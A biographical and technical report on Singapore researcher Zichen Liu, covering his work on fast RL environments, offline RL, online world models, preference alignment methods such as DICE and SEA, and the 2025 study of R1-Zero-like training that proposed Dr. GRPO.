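# Zichen Liu: career and research in reinforcement learning for language models

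## Education, posts and collaborators

Zichen Liu (刘梓辰) is a machine-learning researcher in Singapore who works on reinforcement learning, first for game-playing agents and since 2024 mostly for language models. He is best known for leading a study of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Several groups were already trying to reproduce DeepSeek's result at the time. The study, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), examined how much of that result came from the training and how much from the model DeepSeek started with. It also proposed Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of DeepSeek's training algorithm.

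### Reinforcement learning and language models

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by letting it act and making the actions that earn more reward more likely. Suppose someone asks a language model "What is 7 × 8?" The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible next tokens, perhaps 50% for "56", 20% for "54" and the rest spread over everything else. The trainer draws several answers from this policy, and a simple program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make "56" a little more likely.

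Liu and colleagues define the state at step t as the question q followed by the tokens so far, s_t = (q, o_1, …, o_{t−1}). The policy π picks the next token o_t, which is added to the text to form the next state. The process stops when the model produces an end marker or reaches its token limit. Training aims to find the policy with the highest average reward over a set of questions. A video game fits the same description, with the screen as the state, a joystick move as the action and points as the reward, so researchers can apply ideas from one field to the other.

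A base model is a language model that has learned only to continue text. It may well answer the question about 7 × 8, but it may also write "What is 7 × 9?", because worksheets list questions one after another. Post-training is any training after this first stage, such as training on example answers or RL. DeepSeek skipped the example answers for R1-Zero and applied RL directly to a base model. This works only if the base model already gets some answers right. If every sampled answer is wrong, every reward is zero and, as Liu and colleagues point out, RL has no correct answers to reinforce.

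### Degrees and posts

In a December 2025 copy of his homepage, Liu calls himself a research engineer at Sea AI Lab and lists a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from the National University of Singapore (NUS), with Jiashi Feng as his adviser. He gives no dates for either. Feng was also the last author of the earliest paper on the homepage, *DANCE* (Liu, Liew and colleagues, 2021), a computer-vision paper that appeared in January 2021. According to a footnote in the paper, Liu did most of the work during an internship at Shopee Data Science. Shopee is the e-commerce platform of Sea, which also runs Sea AI Lab, so Liu had worked within the group before he joined the lab.

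Liu's doctorate is less clearly documented. He does not mention one on his homepage, although he gives an NUS computing address there next to his Sea address. The omission is weak evidence against a doctorate, since the homepage's list of papers still stopped at a spring 2025 conference and lacked even the R1-Zero study. In a GitHub profile copied in April 2024, under the account name lkevinzc, he described himself as a "PhD student working on RL" at Sea AI Lab but did not name a university. The university is probably NUS, because he has signed papers with both affiliations since at least June 2022, when *EnvPool* (Weng, Lin and colleagues, 2022) listed him under both.

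Wee Sun Lee of NUS is Liu's likely doctoral adviser. He has written papers with Liu since 2022, but co-authorship does not prove supervision, and Liu's profiles don't list an adviser. By contrast, Bo Liu, a co-author on later work, lists Lee and David Hsu as his doctoral advisers on his profile. Zichen Liu's doctoral start date, thesis and graduation are unconfirmed, as is any change of post in 2026.

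The bibliography page *Zichen Liu* carries a notice that it mixes people with the same or a similar name, and it lists the R1-Zero study alongside papers on underwater navigation, optical fibre and the heating of sheep barns. Affiliations and Liu's homepage usually show which papers are his. His account on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, is named lkevinzc, links to his homepage and shows fifteen papers. Liu and colleagues released the code for the 2021 vision paper under the same account name, with an NUS student address as the contact, which links the early work to him.

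### Sea AI Lab and the recurring co-authors

Sea is a technology company founded in Singapore. Its research lab, Sea AI Lab, says it aims to develop "long-term insights and technologies" for Sea's existing and new businesses. In November 2024, the lab's website still listed Shuicheng Yan, a computer-vision researcher and Sea's chief scientist, as its director. Yan has since moved to the National University of Singapore as a professor, according to the university.

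In a job advertisement, Sea describes the lab's research engineers as working alongside research scientists and focusing on implementing complex algorithms and scaling up models. Liu's record goes beyond that description, since he is the first-listed author on four of the six papers on his homepage.

The R1-Zero study has eight authors, and their affiliations show how closely Sea AI Lab works with local universities. Liu and Penghui Qi listed both the lab and NUS, while Changyu Chen listed the lab and Singapore Management University. Tianyu Pang, Chao Du and Min Lin listed only the lab, Lee listed only NUS, and Wenjun Li listed only Singapore Management University. All the co-authors except Li appear elsewhere in Liu's work.

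Lin has worked with Liu the longest. He was one of the two leaders of EnvPool in 2022, and he is the last author, usually the senior place in machine learning, on most of the papers that Liu has led since. Lee joined with *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2023), which examines the weaknesses of a tree-search method when an agent learns to play from recorded games. The paper is close to Lee's earlier research, which covered game-tree search as early as 2006 and later planning under uncertainty. ML Anthology's *Lee, Wee Sun* lists seven joint works with Liu from 2022 to 2026, and the R1-Zero study brings the total to eight.

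Du worked with Liu, Lee and Lin on *Locality Sensitive Sparse Encoding for Learning World Models Online* (2024) and *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025), two papers about world models, which are learned models that predict the results of an action. He and Chen then joined Liu's work on language models, co-authoring *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) and *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2025). Both papers are about preference alignment, which is post-training on judgements of which of two answers is better. The homepage marks Chen and Liu together at the head of the second paper's author list. Chen also worked with Liu, Lee and Lin on *GEM* (2026), a collection of practice environments for language-model agents.

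Pang first appears on the *Bootstrapping* paper. Qi joined for the R1-Zero study, where he, Liu, Chen and Li are the core contributors and Liu is the sole project lead. Later in 2025, Qi was first author and Liu second on *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, with Pang, Du, Lee and Lin. Qi and Liu also co-authored *SPIRAL* (2026), on learning to reason through self-play. Qi brought experience with large-scale training. Sea AI Lab lists an earlier paper by Qi, Lin and others on splitting the training of a large model over many processors without leaving any idle.

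### Early work in vision and engineering

DANCE, the paper from the Shopee internship, is about instance segmentation, which means finding every object in an image, naming it and marking its exact shape. The usual method decides whether each pixel in a box around the object belongs to it, which takes 784 decisions for a 28 × 28 grid. A contour method instead predicts the object's outline, and an outline of 128 points with two coordinates each is only 256 numbers. Contour methods need less computation but had been less accurate.

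Liu and colleagues built DANCE on DeepSnake, an existing method that places points on a rough outline of an object and moves them step by step to its edge. In training, DeepSnake spaces points evenly around the rough and true outlines and pairs them in order. Because the outlines differ in length from place to place, the pairs become misaligned and the paths between them cross, for instance around a person's legs. DANCE cuts both outlines where they meet and pairs the points within each piece. It also predicts a weight for each point, so that points already on the edge stay there while the others move. In the team's tests on the COCO image collection, the new pairing added 0.8 points of average precision (a score out of 100 for how well the predicted shapes match the true ones) and the weights added 0.7.

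The best version of DANCE scored 38.1, compared with 30.3 for DeepSnake and 38.3 for a strong version of Mask R-CNN, the standard pixel method. Part of the gap between DANCE and DeepSnake came from their different underlying networks rather than the two ideas. When the team ran both with the same network and detector in a faster setting, DANCE scored 34.6 to DeepSnake's 31.0 and took slightly less time per image. Liu and Jun Hao Liew of NUS contributed equally to the paper.

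Mosec, from the same year, is engineering software for turning a trained model into an online service, not a research result. Mosec's *Machine Learning Model Serving made Efficient in the Cloud* describes a web layer in Rust, a fast programming language, under an interface in Python, the language most machine-learning researchers use. Its main technique is dynamic batching, in which the server collects requests from different users, runs them through the model together and returns each result to the user who requested it. This keeps the graphics processor busy, which handles many inputs at once far more efficiently than one after another. The project's suggested citation, Yang, Liu and Cheng (2021), in *MOSEC*, lists Keming Yang first, then Liu and Philip Cheng, without specifying what each contributed.

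Liu came to RL through EnvPool, which addresses a bottleneck specific to the field. Unlike an image classifier, which learns from a fixed set of pictures, an RL agent has to generate its own data by acting, so training can go no faster than the game or simulator runs. DQN, DeepMind's early game-playing system, needed eight days and 200 million frames to learn a single Atari game. The agent's neural network runs on fast, expensive accelerators, which sit idle while the game runs, usually on ordinary processors.

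Running many copies of the game in parallel helps, up to a point. The common approach runs each copy in a separate Python process, sends one action to each and waits for all of them to finish, so every step takes as long as the slowest copy. Weng and colleagues moved the work into C++, a faster language, and removed the need to wait for every copy. With N copies running, EnvPool returns results as soon as the first M finish. If N is 4 and M is 3, the agent gets three new screens and chooses its next moves while the fourth copy is still working. For algorithms that need results from every copy at each step, M can be set equal to N.

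The team sent random actions to the simulators, with no learning, to measure the simulators alone. The laptop had 12 processor cores, and the server, an NVIDIA DGX-A100, had 256. MuJoCo is a physics simulator for robot bodies.

| Method | Atari, laptop (frames/s) | Atari, server (frames/s) | MuJoCo, server (steps/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy after another | 4,893 | 4,640 | 11,569 |
| Python processes | 15,863 | 71,943 | 163,656 |
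| Sample Factory | 28,216 | 707,494 | 1,573,262 |
| EnvPool, waiting for all copies | 37,396 | 427,851 | 949,787 |
| EnvPool, not waiting | 49,439 | 891,286 | 2,363,864 |
| EnvPool, not waiting, one instance per memory group | – | 1,069,922 | 3,134,287 |

The paper's headline speedups of 14.9 times on Atari and 19.2 times on MuJoCo compare the last row with Python processes. Compared with Sample Factory, the best earlier system, the speedup is about 1.5 times on Atari and 2 times on MuJoCo. On the server, EnvPool is slower than Sample Factory when EnvPool has to wait for every copy of the environment.

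EnvPool speeds up real training less, because updating the network still takes time. A training run with eight copies of the Atari game Breakout took 200 minutes when the copies ran one after another, and about 73 with EnvPool. The team also trained an agent to master Pong on a laptop in five minutes, compared with 100 for an older implementation, but they used 64 copies of the game and retuned the settings, and the agent needed more frames to learn the same amount.

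Liu was one of the EnvPool paper's twelve authors. According to the paper, Jiayi Weng and Lin designed and built the core. Liu worked on connecting EnvPool to Acme, DeepMind's RL library, and was one of four people who ran the training experiments. In the Acme tests, an agent learning to make a simulated cheetah run reached a similar final score with EnvPool in less than half the time it took with a widely used alternative.

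Weng and colleagues acknowledged that a game written in Python gets no faster until somebody rewrites it in C++. They also noted that when simulators produce data much faster than the agent can learn from it, more of that data comes from older versions of the policy, so the field would need algorithms that learn better from old data.

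## From game-playing agents to language-model alignment, 2022 to 2025

After EnvPool, which made it faster to collect new experience, Liu's next project was on offline RL. In offline RL, an agent learns only from recordings, such as logs of another player's games, and cannot try moves itself. Researchers want to use offline RL in fields like robotics and health care, where trial and error can be expensive or dangerous.

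### Learning from recorded games

One of the strongest offline methods at the time was MuZero Unplugged, a version of DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero. It learns a world model and uses it to plan by Monte Carlo tree search. From the current position, the search picks an action, uses the world model to predict the reward and the next position, and repeats this to build a tree of possible futures, returning most often to the branches that look best. The policy then learns to choose each action in proportion to how often the search tried it.

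Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model*, argued that deep search works poorly when an agent learns only from recorded play. The world model is accurate only near positions in the recordings. A deep search soon leaves that region, and each wrong prediction becomes the starting point for the next. Unlike an agent that can play, an offline agent cannot try a bad move and see it fail.

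The team's replacement, ROSMO, looks only one step ahead. For an action a in state s, the world model predicts a reward r and a next state s′. The value of the action is then q(s, a) = r + γv(s′), where v is a learned estimate of future reward and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The action's advantage is how much better it is than expected, adv(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s). The policy learns to match this target:

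p(a | s) = π(a | s) · exp(adv(s, a)) / Z(s)

Here π is a recent copy of the policy, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose π gives two actions 50% each and their advantages are +1 and −1. Their weights are e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, so the target is 88% for the first and 12% for the second. Even one step can lead outside the recorded region, so ROSMO adds a regularising term that trains the policy to imitate recorded actions with a positive advantage.

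The team first tested their explanation on small control tasks. In a game of catching a falling ball, they recorded a player whose actions they replaced with random ones half the time. Trained on these recordings, MuZero Unplugged scored 0.40 on average and ROSMO scored 0.92, where 1 is perfect. Limiting the depth of MuZero's search also recovered much of its lost performance, which is the most direct evidence that deep search was the problem.

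On 12 Atari games, ROSMO scored 194% and MuZero Unplugged 151%, where 100% is the score of the agent that made the recordings. The lead is 43 percentage points, or a relative gain of 28%, though the abstract gives it as 43%. ROSMO also reached 150% in one hour, while MuZero Unplugged took 17.8 hours on the same hardware.

MuZero Unplugged was closed-source, so the team compared ROSMO with their own scaled-down version of it. ROSMO might not beat the full-size original. They used only 12 of the benchmark's 46 games, because running every method on all of them would have taken a single graphics processor about two years. Liu was first author and, with Zhongwen Xu, corresponding author.

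### World models that do not forget

ROSMO learns from a fixed set of recordings, but when an agent learns while it plays, its data changes as it improves. In a maze, for example, it wanders everywhere at first but later sees little beyond the shortest path. A neural network uses the same weights for every position, so fitting it to the latest data can make its predictions worse for the rest of the maze, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The usual solution is to store all past data and keep retraining on it, which takes more memory and computation the longer the agent runs.

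Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Locality Sensitive Sparse Encoding for Learning World Models Online*, avoided the retraining by using linear regression. Regression needs only running totals of past data, just as a sum and a count are enough to update an average. Let φ(x) be a list of numbers, or features, that describes a state and action x, and let y be the change in state that followed. The model predicts y as φ(x)ᵀW, and the weights that best fit all the data so far are:

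W = A⁻¹B, where A = Σ φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ and B = Σ φ(x)yᵀ

Each new observation adds one term to A and one to B. Old observations keep their full weight in the totals, so new ones cannot overwrite them.

A linear model can describe complicated behaviour only if its features are rich enough. The team's encoder, Losse, multiplies the input by fixed random numbers and places each result on a grid. If the grid has edges at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the value 1.7 becomes [0, 0.7, 0.3, 0] and 1.2 becomes [0, 0.2, 0.8, 0]. The non-zero entries are the value's distances from the two nearest edges. Ordinary binning would treat 1.7 and 1.2 as the same because both lie between 1 and 2. A three-dimensional grid with ten bins per side has 1,000 features, of which at most eight are non-zero for any input.

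Those zeros reduce the computation each update needs. Recomputing all the weights for one such grid requires inverting a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, and the work grows roughly with the cube of the matrix's width. Losse recomputes only the weights of the eight active features, so it inverts an 8 × 8 matrix, which takes about two million times less work. The work per update stays the same however long the agent has been running.

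The team tested Losse in Dyna, a classic design in which an agent learns both from real experience and from experience simulated with its world model. In a simple maze, neural world models failed unless retrained on all past data, while Losse helped the agent learn faster. On three simulated-robot tasks, Losse matched or beat full retraining. But it has less capacity than a deep network. When removing noise from images, it made smaller errors than a neural network on patches of up to 25 pixels but larger errors on patches of 49. The team had not tried it on camera images or on complex bodies such as a humanoid robot.

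Liu returned to the idea with Guoji Fu, who contributed equally, and other colleagues in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025). The 2024 agent still learned a policy and a value function, which both depend on the task's reward, but the new agent has neither. It draws random sequences of actions, simulates each one in the world model, keeps those with the highest reward and draws the next batch close to them. After a few rounds, it carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again. When the task changes, the physics stays the same, so the agent can keep its world model and swap in the new reward.

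The team also added a penalty on large weights to the 2024 update rule, because recomputing a few weights at a time may never settle on the best solution when data are scarce. They then proved that the model's regret, which is its total extra error compared with the best fixed model in hindsight, grows no faster than √(K²D log T), where K is the number of active features, D the number of all features and T the number of steps. The average extra error per step therefore shrinks towards zero.

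Two of the proof's assumptions, which Liu and colleagues call mild, fit a robot arm poorly, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem. One assumption requires every change in the state to be non-negative, but an arm moves both backward and forward. The other requires new data to lie closer and closer to the average of the old data, which is unlikely when the arm switches tasks.

For those experiments the team built Continual Bench, which places six tasks, such as opening a door and pressing a button, around one robot arm. An earlier benchmark had used the same input slot for a door handle and a drawer handle. Because a door swings and a drawer slides, the same pull had contradictory results, and no single world model could predict both. After learning the six tasks in turn, the new agent averaged a 72.9% success rate across them. An agent with a neural world model retrained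 on all past data reached 73.1%. That agent reached 61.8% when it used only a sample of the past data, and 24.9% when it used only data from the current task.

### A model that grades its own answers

The first language-model paper on Liu's homepage dates from June 2024 and concerns preference alignment. In the standard method, developers train a reward model to predict the judgement on each pair of answers. They then use RL to raise the language model's reward while keeping it close to a reference model, usually a copy from before this training. For a question x and an answer y, the best policy for this goal is:

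π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

β sets how strongly the reference model constrains the policy. The formula matches ROSMO's target, except that a reward replaces the advantage.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns the formula round to express the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

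A preference depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same question, so the Z term cancels. DPO can therefore train the language model on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, it minimises this loss:

−log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as training raises the preferred answer's probability, relative to the reference model, more than the rejected answer's.

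*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a DPO-trained model to score answers without a separate reward model. An answer's score, called its "implicit reward", is β times the log ratio of the trained model's probability for that answer to the reference model's. The method, DICE, generates 16 answers to each question with the model and ranks them by implicit reward. The best and worst form a new preference pair for another round of DPO, with the current model as the new reference. Changyu Chen and Liu contributed equally, and Chen did the work during an internship at Sea AI Lab.

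The implicit reward favours long answers. In the first round, the winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. The team therefore subtracted a small penalty for each character and searched for the value that made winning and losing answers about equally long. For one of their models, this value was 0.023.

The following pair uses invented numbers, with β = 0.1. The log probabilities are natural logarithms of the probability of the whole answer.

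| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability, trained model | −300 | −270 |
| Log probability, reference model | −320 | −285 |
| Implicit reward | 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 | 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 |
| Length in characters | 900 | 800 |
| Length penalty | 20.7 | 18.4 |
| Final score | −18.7 | −16.9 |

A has the higher implicit reward, but B scores higher after the length penalty, so B becomes the preferred answer. When the next round starts, the model and its new reference are identical, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) ≈ 0.69. If training raises B's log probability by 2 and lowers A's by 3, the difference inside σ becomes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the loss falls to about 0.47.

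The team tested DICE on two open models already trained with DPO. The scores below come from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. Each score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, adjusted for answer length.

| Further training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.69 | 18.20 |
| Two rounds of DPO on the old pairs | 4.96 | 21.04 |
| Two rounds, with the model prompted to grade its answers | 14.14 | 21.80 |
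| Two rounds of DICE | 20.71 | 27.55 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that much of the gain from training a model on its own judgements comes from using fresh answers by the current model instead of old answers by other models. The model was also a fairly good judge, with choices that matched GPT-4o's on 69.8% of 500 pairs, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data.

The length penalty helped most, raising Zephyr's first-round score from 13.3 to 18.9. The team also mixed in some of the original preference pairs to prevent forgetting, which raised the score only to 19.0. They saw no steady gains beyond three rounds. They chose β using AlpacaEval 2 scores for both DICE and the competing methods, so the scores for all the trained models are probably somewhat inflated.

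The better DICE model scored higher than Google's Gemini Pro (24.4) but lower than the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (30.2). Both of those models are now several generations old, so each DICE model's gain over its starting model matters more than the ranking.

### Choosing which answers to compare

DICE used no new human judgements. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considered the case where people do provide new judgements, but each one costs money. Liu and colleagues presented the work at LanGame, a workshop at NeurIPS 2024.

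Liu's team treated alignment as a contextual dueling bandit. A bandit problem is like choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts, where each pull earns money and reveals something about the machine. In the contextual version, the player sees some information before each choice. In the dueling version, the player picks two options and learns only which is better. For a language model, the question is the context, two answers are the options, and a human judge picks the better one. The team assumed the judge prefers y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is the logistic function and r is the judge's hidden reward. If the two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, the judge prefers the better answer 73% of the time.

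Which two answers to show depends on who is judging them. A chatbot's users should see two good answers, because they came for help. Paid annotators can also judge a poor answer if their judgement would be informative, since in their case only the final model matters.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, handles this uncertainty by keeping a range of plausible reward functions, drawing one at random and acting as if it were true. When data are scarce, the draws differ widely and the system tries many things. As data accumulate, the draws agree and it settles on the best choice. A language model has too many possible answers and too many parameters for the exact method, so the team's system, SEA, approximates it:

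1. The language model writes 20 candidate answers to a question.
2. SEA picks one of 20 small reward models at random and takes the answer it scores highest.
3. For users, SEA picks reward models at random until one favours a different answer. For annotators, it takes the answer whose result against the first is most in dispute among the reward models.
4. The judge picks the winner, and the reward models train on the result.
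5. The language model trains on the pair with DPO or a similar method.

Suppose the first answer is A, and three reward models estimate its chance of beating B at 48%, 50% and 52%, and its chance of beating C at 10%, 50% and 90%. Comparing A with C is more useful, because the result will show which reward model is wrong. After the first 1,000 samples, SEA also uses the reward models to label about 30% of the training pairs, which further reduces the number of judgements needed.

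The team trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with at most 50,000 judgements each. SEA reached the same win rates as ordinary online DPO with between a fifth and a half as many judgements. It also beat two earlier exploration methods, XPO and APL.

However, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, rather than people, made the judgements and also scored the final summaries. SEA also learned fastest in a smaller test with GPT-4o mini as the judge, although the results were noisier. SEA reduces only the number of judgements needed, since it generates 20 answers for every pair it submits and has to train extra reward models.

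### Oat

The team built Oat, an open-source framework for online training, to run these experiments and released it in October 2024. The suggested citation on Oat's PyPI page lists Liu first, followed by Chen, Xinyi Wan, Chao Du, Wee Sun Lee and Min Lin.

Oat divides the work into three parts. The actor runs the current language model to generate answers. The oracle evaluates them, and can be a reward model, another language model or a simple rule. The learner updates the language model and sends the new weights back to the actor. Each part can use software suited to its job. For example, a large oracle can run on Mosec, Liu's earlier serving project.

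Liu and colleagues compared Oat with the online DPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL, a widely used training library, on eight A100 GPUs. Oat processed each batch up to 2.5 times as fast, with the largest gain at 2.8 billion parameters. Most of the time saved came from generating answers faster. The learning step was slower in this setup because Oat reserved half the GPUs for it and left them idle while the others produced new data.

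### What carried over from games

Liu gives no reason on his homepage for moving to language models, so this report infers the links between the two periods from his papers. The clearest evidence is an appendix in which Liu and colleagues liken SEA to Dyna. SEA's reward models correspond to Dyna's world model, and the pairs they label to its simulated experience. SEA doesn't have to predict a next state, because each exchange ends after one answer. In the appendix, Liu and colleagues cite ROSMO and Losse and leave forgetting to future work.

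The other links are practical. SEA and Losse both learn from data the current agent has just produced and try to learn more from each piece of real experience. The Oat team compared slow text generation to slow games and cited EnvPool as a model for running many copies in parallel. Liu also kept working on RL for control after his move to language models, with the continual-learning paper appearing in 2025.

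By then, much of the research on language models had turned to reasoning. Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, traces the training methods for reasoning models back to RL from human feedback, though their rewards often come from rules instead of preferences. The RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* gives the example of Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project from early 2025 that used simple rule-based rewards and dropped the penalty for moving away from a reference model. Preference training remains in use, and Lambert (2026) covers both approaches in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. On 26 January 2025, days after the release of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Oat's developers also added support for maths rewards that a program can check.

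## The study of R1-Zero training and Dr. GRPO

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported that RL raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a US maths competition for high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers also grew much longer. In one, it interrupted its work on an algebra problem to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment" and went back over its steps. DeepSeek took this "aha moment" as evidence that RL alone could produce self-reflection. Within days, other groups reported the same behaviour in much smaller models, usually along with longer answers.

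### Self-reflection before any training

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, a blog post of 7 February, checked whether base models already rechecked their own work. They had each model answer 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset eight times at each of ten temperatures, which set how random the choice of tokens is. They then searched each model's 40,000 answers for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again". They left out "wait" because it often appears without any real rechecking.

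Liu and colleagues found such phrases in every model family they tried except Llama 3. The phrases were most common in Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models, which most of the small-scale reproductions had started from.

Much of this reflection was useless. Qwen2.5-Math-7B sometimes caught a real mistake, but it also changed right answers to wrong ones or repeated itself. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, most reflective phrases appeared in wrong answers. That doesn't prove that rechecking did harm, since a model may recheck more on harder questions.

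To study answer length, the team then used Oat to train Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. An answer earned 0 if the program could not read it, 0.1 if it was readable but wrong, and 1 if it was right. Answers became shorter at first, then longer from step 88.

Liu and colleagues attribute the turn to the reward. Before step 88, the model was mostly learning to earn the 0.1, which only required it to finish within the token limit and put its answer in the right place, so long, rambling answers disappeared. After that, it could earn more only by finding a correct equation, so it tried more combinations in each answer. The explanation fits the curves, but the team reported no run with a different reward scheme to test it directly. In a second run, on MATH questions, the number of reflective phrases did not rise and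 fall with answer length. That run was still going when they published.

DeepSeek's own counts show that RL did change R1-Zero's behaviour. Reflective words became five to seven times as frequent, and "wait", nearly absent early on, spiked after step 8,000. This is compatible with the blog post if RL amplified a habit the base model already had. The spike in "wait" is hard to interpret because DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy then jumped.

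Liu and colleagues suggested that RL gradually turns useless reflection into useful reflection. If so, the process is incomplete, because Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, trained Qwen2.5-32B with RL and still found what it calls "Oops moments". In these, the model reaches the right answer, rechecks it and replaces it with a wrong one.

### What the base models could already do

Liu led the full paper, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which followed in March 2025 and appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) that year. Liu and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from, also showed the "aha moment" before any RL. The blog post had not covered this model. They added judgements by GPT-4o mini to the keyword search, to catch reflection that used none of the keywords and to discard false matches.

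RL still made a large difference. On 500 MATH questions, R1-Zero correctly answered most of those that DeepSeek-V3-Base got wrong, and its correct answers averaged 4,965 characters, up from 621. To test whether reflection helped, the team sampled 100 more answers to each question on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once. On nearly half of them, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without. The team noted that reflection might still help during training by leading the model to explore more.

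An appendix to DeepSeek's paper supports the view that the base model mattered. DeepSeek-AI writes there that DeepSeek-V3-Base saw a large amount of reasoning text in pretraining, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the company did not add these pages deliberately.

The results for Qwen2.5-Math were more surprising, because the model did best with no prompt template. Researchers usually wrap a question in a template, such as a short description of a conversation between a user and an assistant, so that a base model answers the question instead of continuing it. Without a template, Qwen2.5-Math's average score was about 60% higher, in relative terms, than with 4-shot prompting, which puts four solved examples before the question.

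Liu and colleagues hypothesised that Qwen's developers had pretrained it on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question its most familiar prompt. They could not confirm this because they had no access to the training data. They tested whether such text would help by giving Llama-3.2-3B extra pretraining before RL, and averaged the scores over five maths benchmarks.

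| Extra pretraining | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Maths text | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| Maths text, then joined questions and answers | 0.1 | 20.7 |

Maths pretraining clearly raised what RL could achieve with Llama. It doesn't follow that Qwen's developers used the same kind of text.

The template result also affects how much of the improvement can be attributed to RL. When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with three different templates, the starting scores differed widely, but all the runs could reach about 40% given suitable questions. With Qwen's own template, even training on grade-school problems nearly doubled the score on much harder tests. Some of the improvement therefore came from recovering ability that the template had suppressed. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 26.5 with a template, 38.2 without one and 51.4 after RL, so the gain is 24.9 points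 over the score with a template but 13.2 over the score without one.

That last model took 27 hours to train on eight A100 GPUs and scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, then a record for 7B models but long since surpassed. AIME has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the model solved 13. It averaged 53.5 on the other four benchmarks, below the 55.9 of an earlier model, PRIME-Zero-7B, so its overall lead came from AIME.

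### Two biases in GRPO

GRPO is a simpler relative of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older RL algorithm that usually trains a second large network to predict rewards. GRPO does without this network. It samples G answers o₁, …, o_G to the same question q and compares their rewards R₁, …, R_G. The advantage of answer i is:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Leaving out an optional penalty for moving away from a reference model, GRPO maximises the average over questions of:

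(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min[ρᵢₜÂᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âᵢ]

|oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the current policy's probability for token t divided by the probability under the policy that wrote the answer. It starts at 1, and the clip removes the incentive to push it further than ε from 1 in the direction the advantage favours.

To find out which of these terms belong, Liu and colleagues started from the goal of training, the average reward. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The gradient, the direction in which to change the model's weights, is therefore the average of:

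Σₜ ∇log π(oₜ | q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁) · (R − B)

B is a baseline that makes the estimate less noisy. It can be any number that does not depend on the chosen token, because the probabilities of all possible tokens add up to 1, so the baseline's effect averages out to zero. Using the group's mean reward as B gives the Dr. GRPO update, which is GRPO's update without the divisions by |oᵢ| and std(R).

The group mean includes the answer's own reward, so it depends on the chosen tokens. Liu and colleagues answered this objection in an appendix by showing that, for a group of G answers, using the mean reward of the other answers instead would multiply every advantage by G/(G − 1), a constant that adjusting the learning rate can offset.

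Suppose a model writes four answers to a question and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the GRPO advantage is 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 for the right answer and −0.25/0.433 = −0.577 for each wrong one. GRPO then divides each advantage evenly among the answer's tokens.

| Answer | GRPO, per token | Dr. GRPO, per token |
|---|---|---|
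| Right, 100 tokens | 0.0173 | 0.75 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.00577 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.000577 | −0.25 |

The Dr. GRPO values are correct up to a constant factor, since the code divides them all by the same number, such as the token limit. Under GRPO, each token of the long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty that a token of the short one gets. Training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Among right answers, GRPO's division by length favours the short ones.

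The team found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not include it. They suggest that it came from pretraining code, where every text has the same length and dividing by length is harmless. It is unclear whether this division affected R1-Zero. The objective in DeepSeek-AI's R1 paper has one ratio for the whole answer and no division by length.

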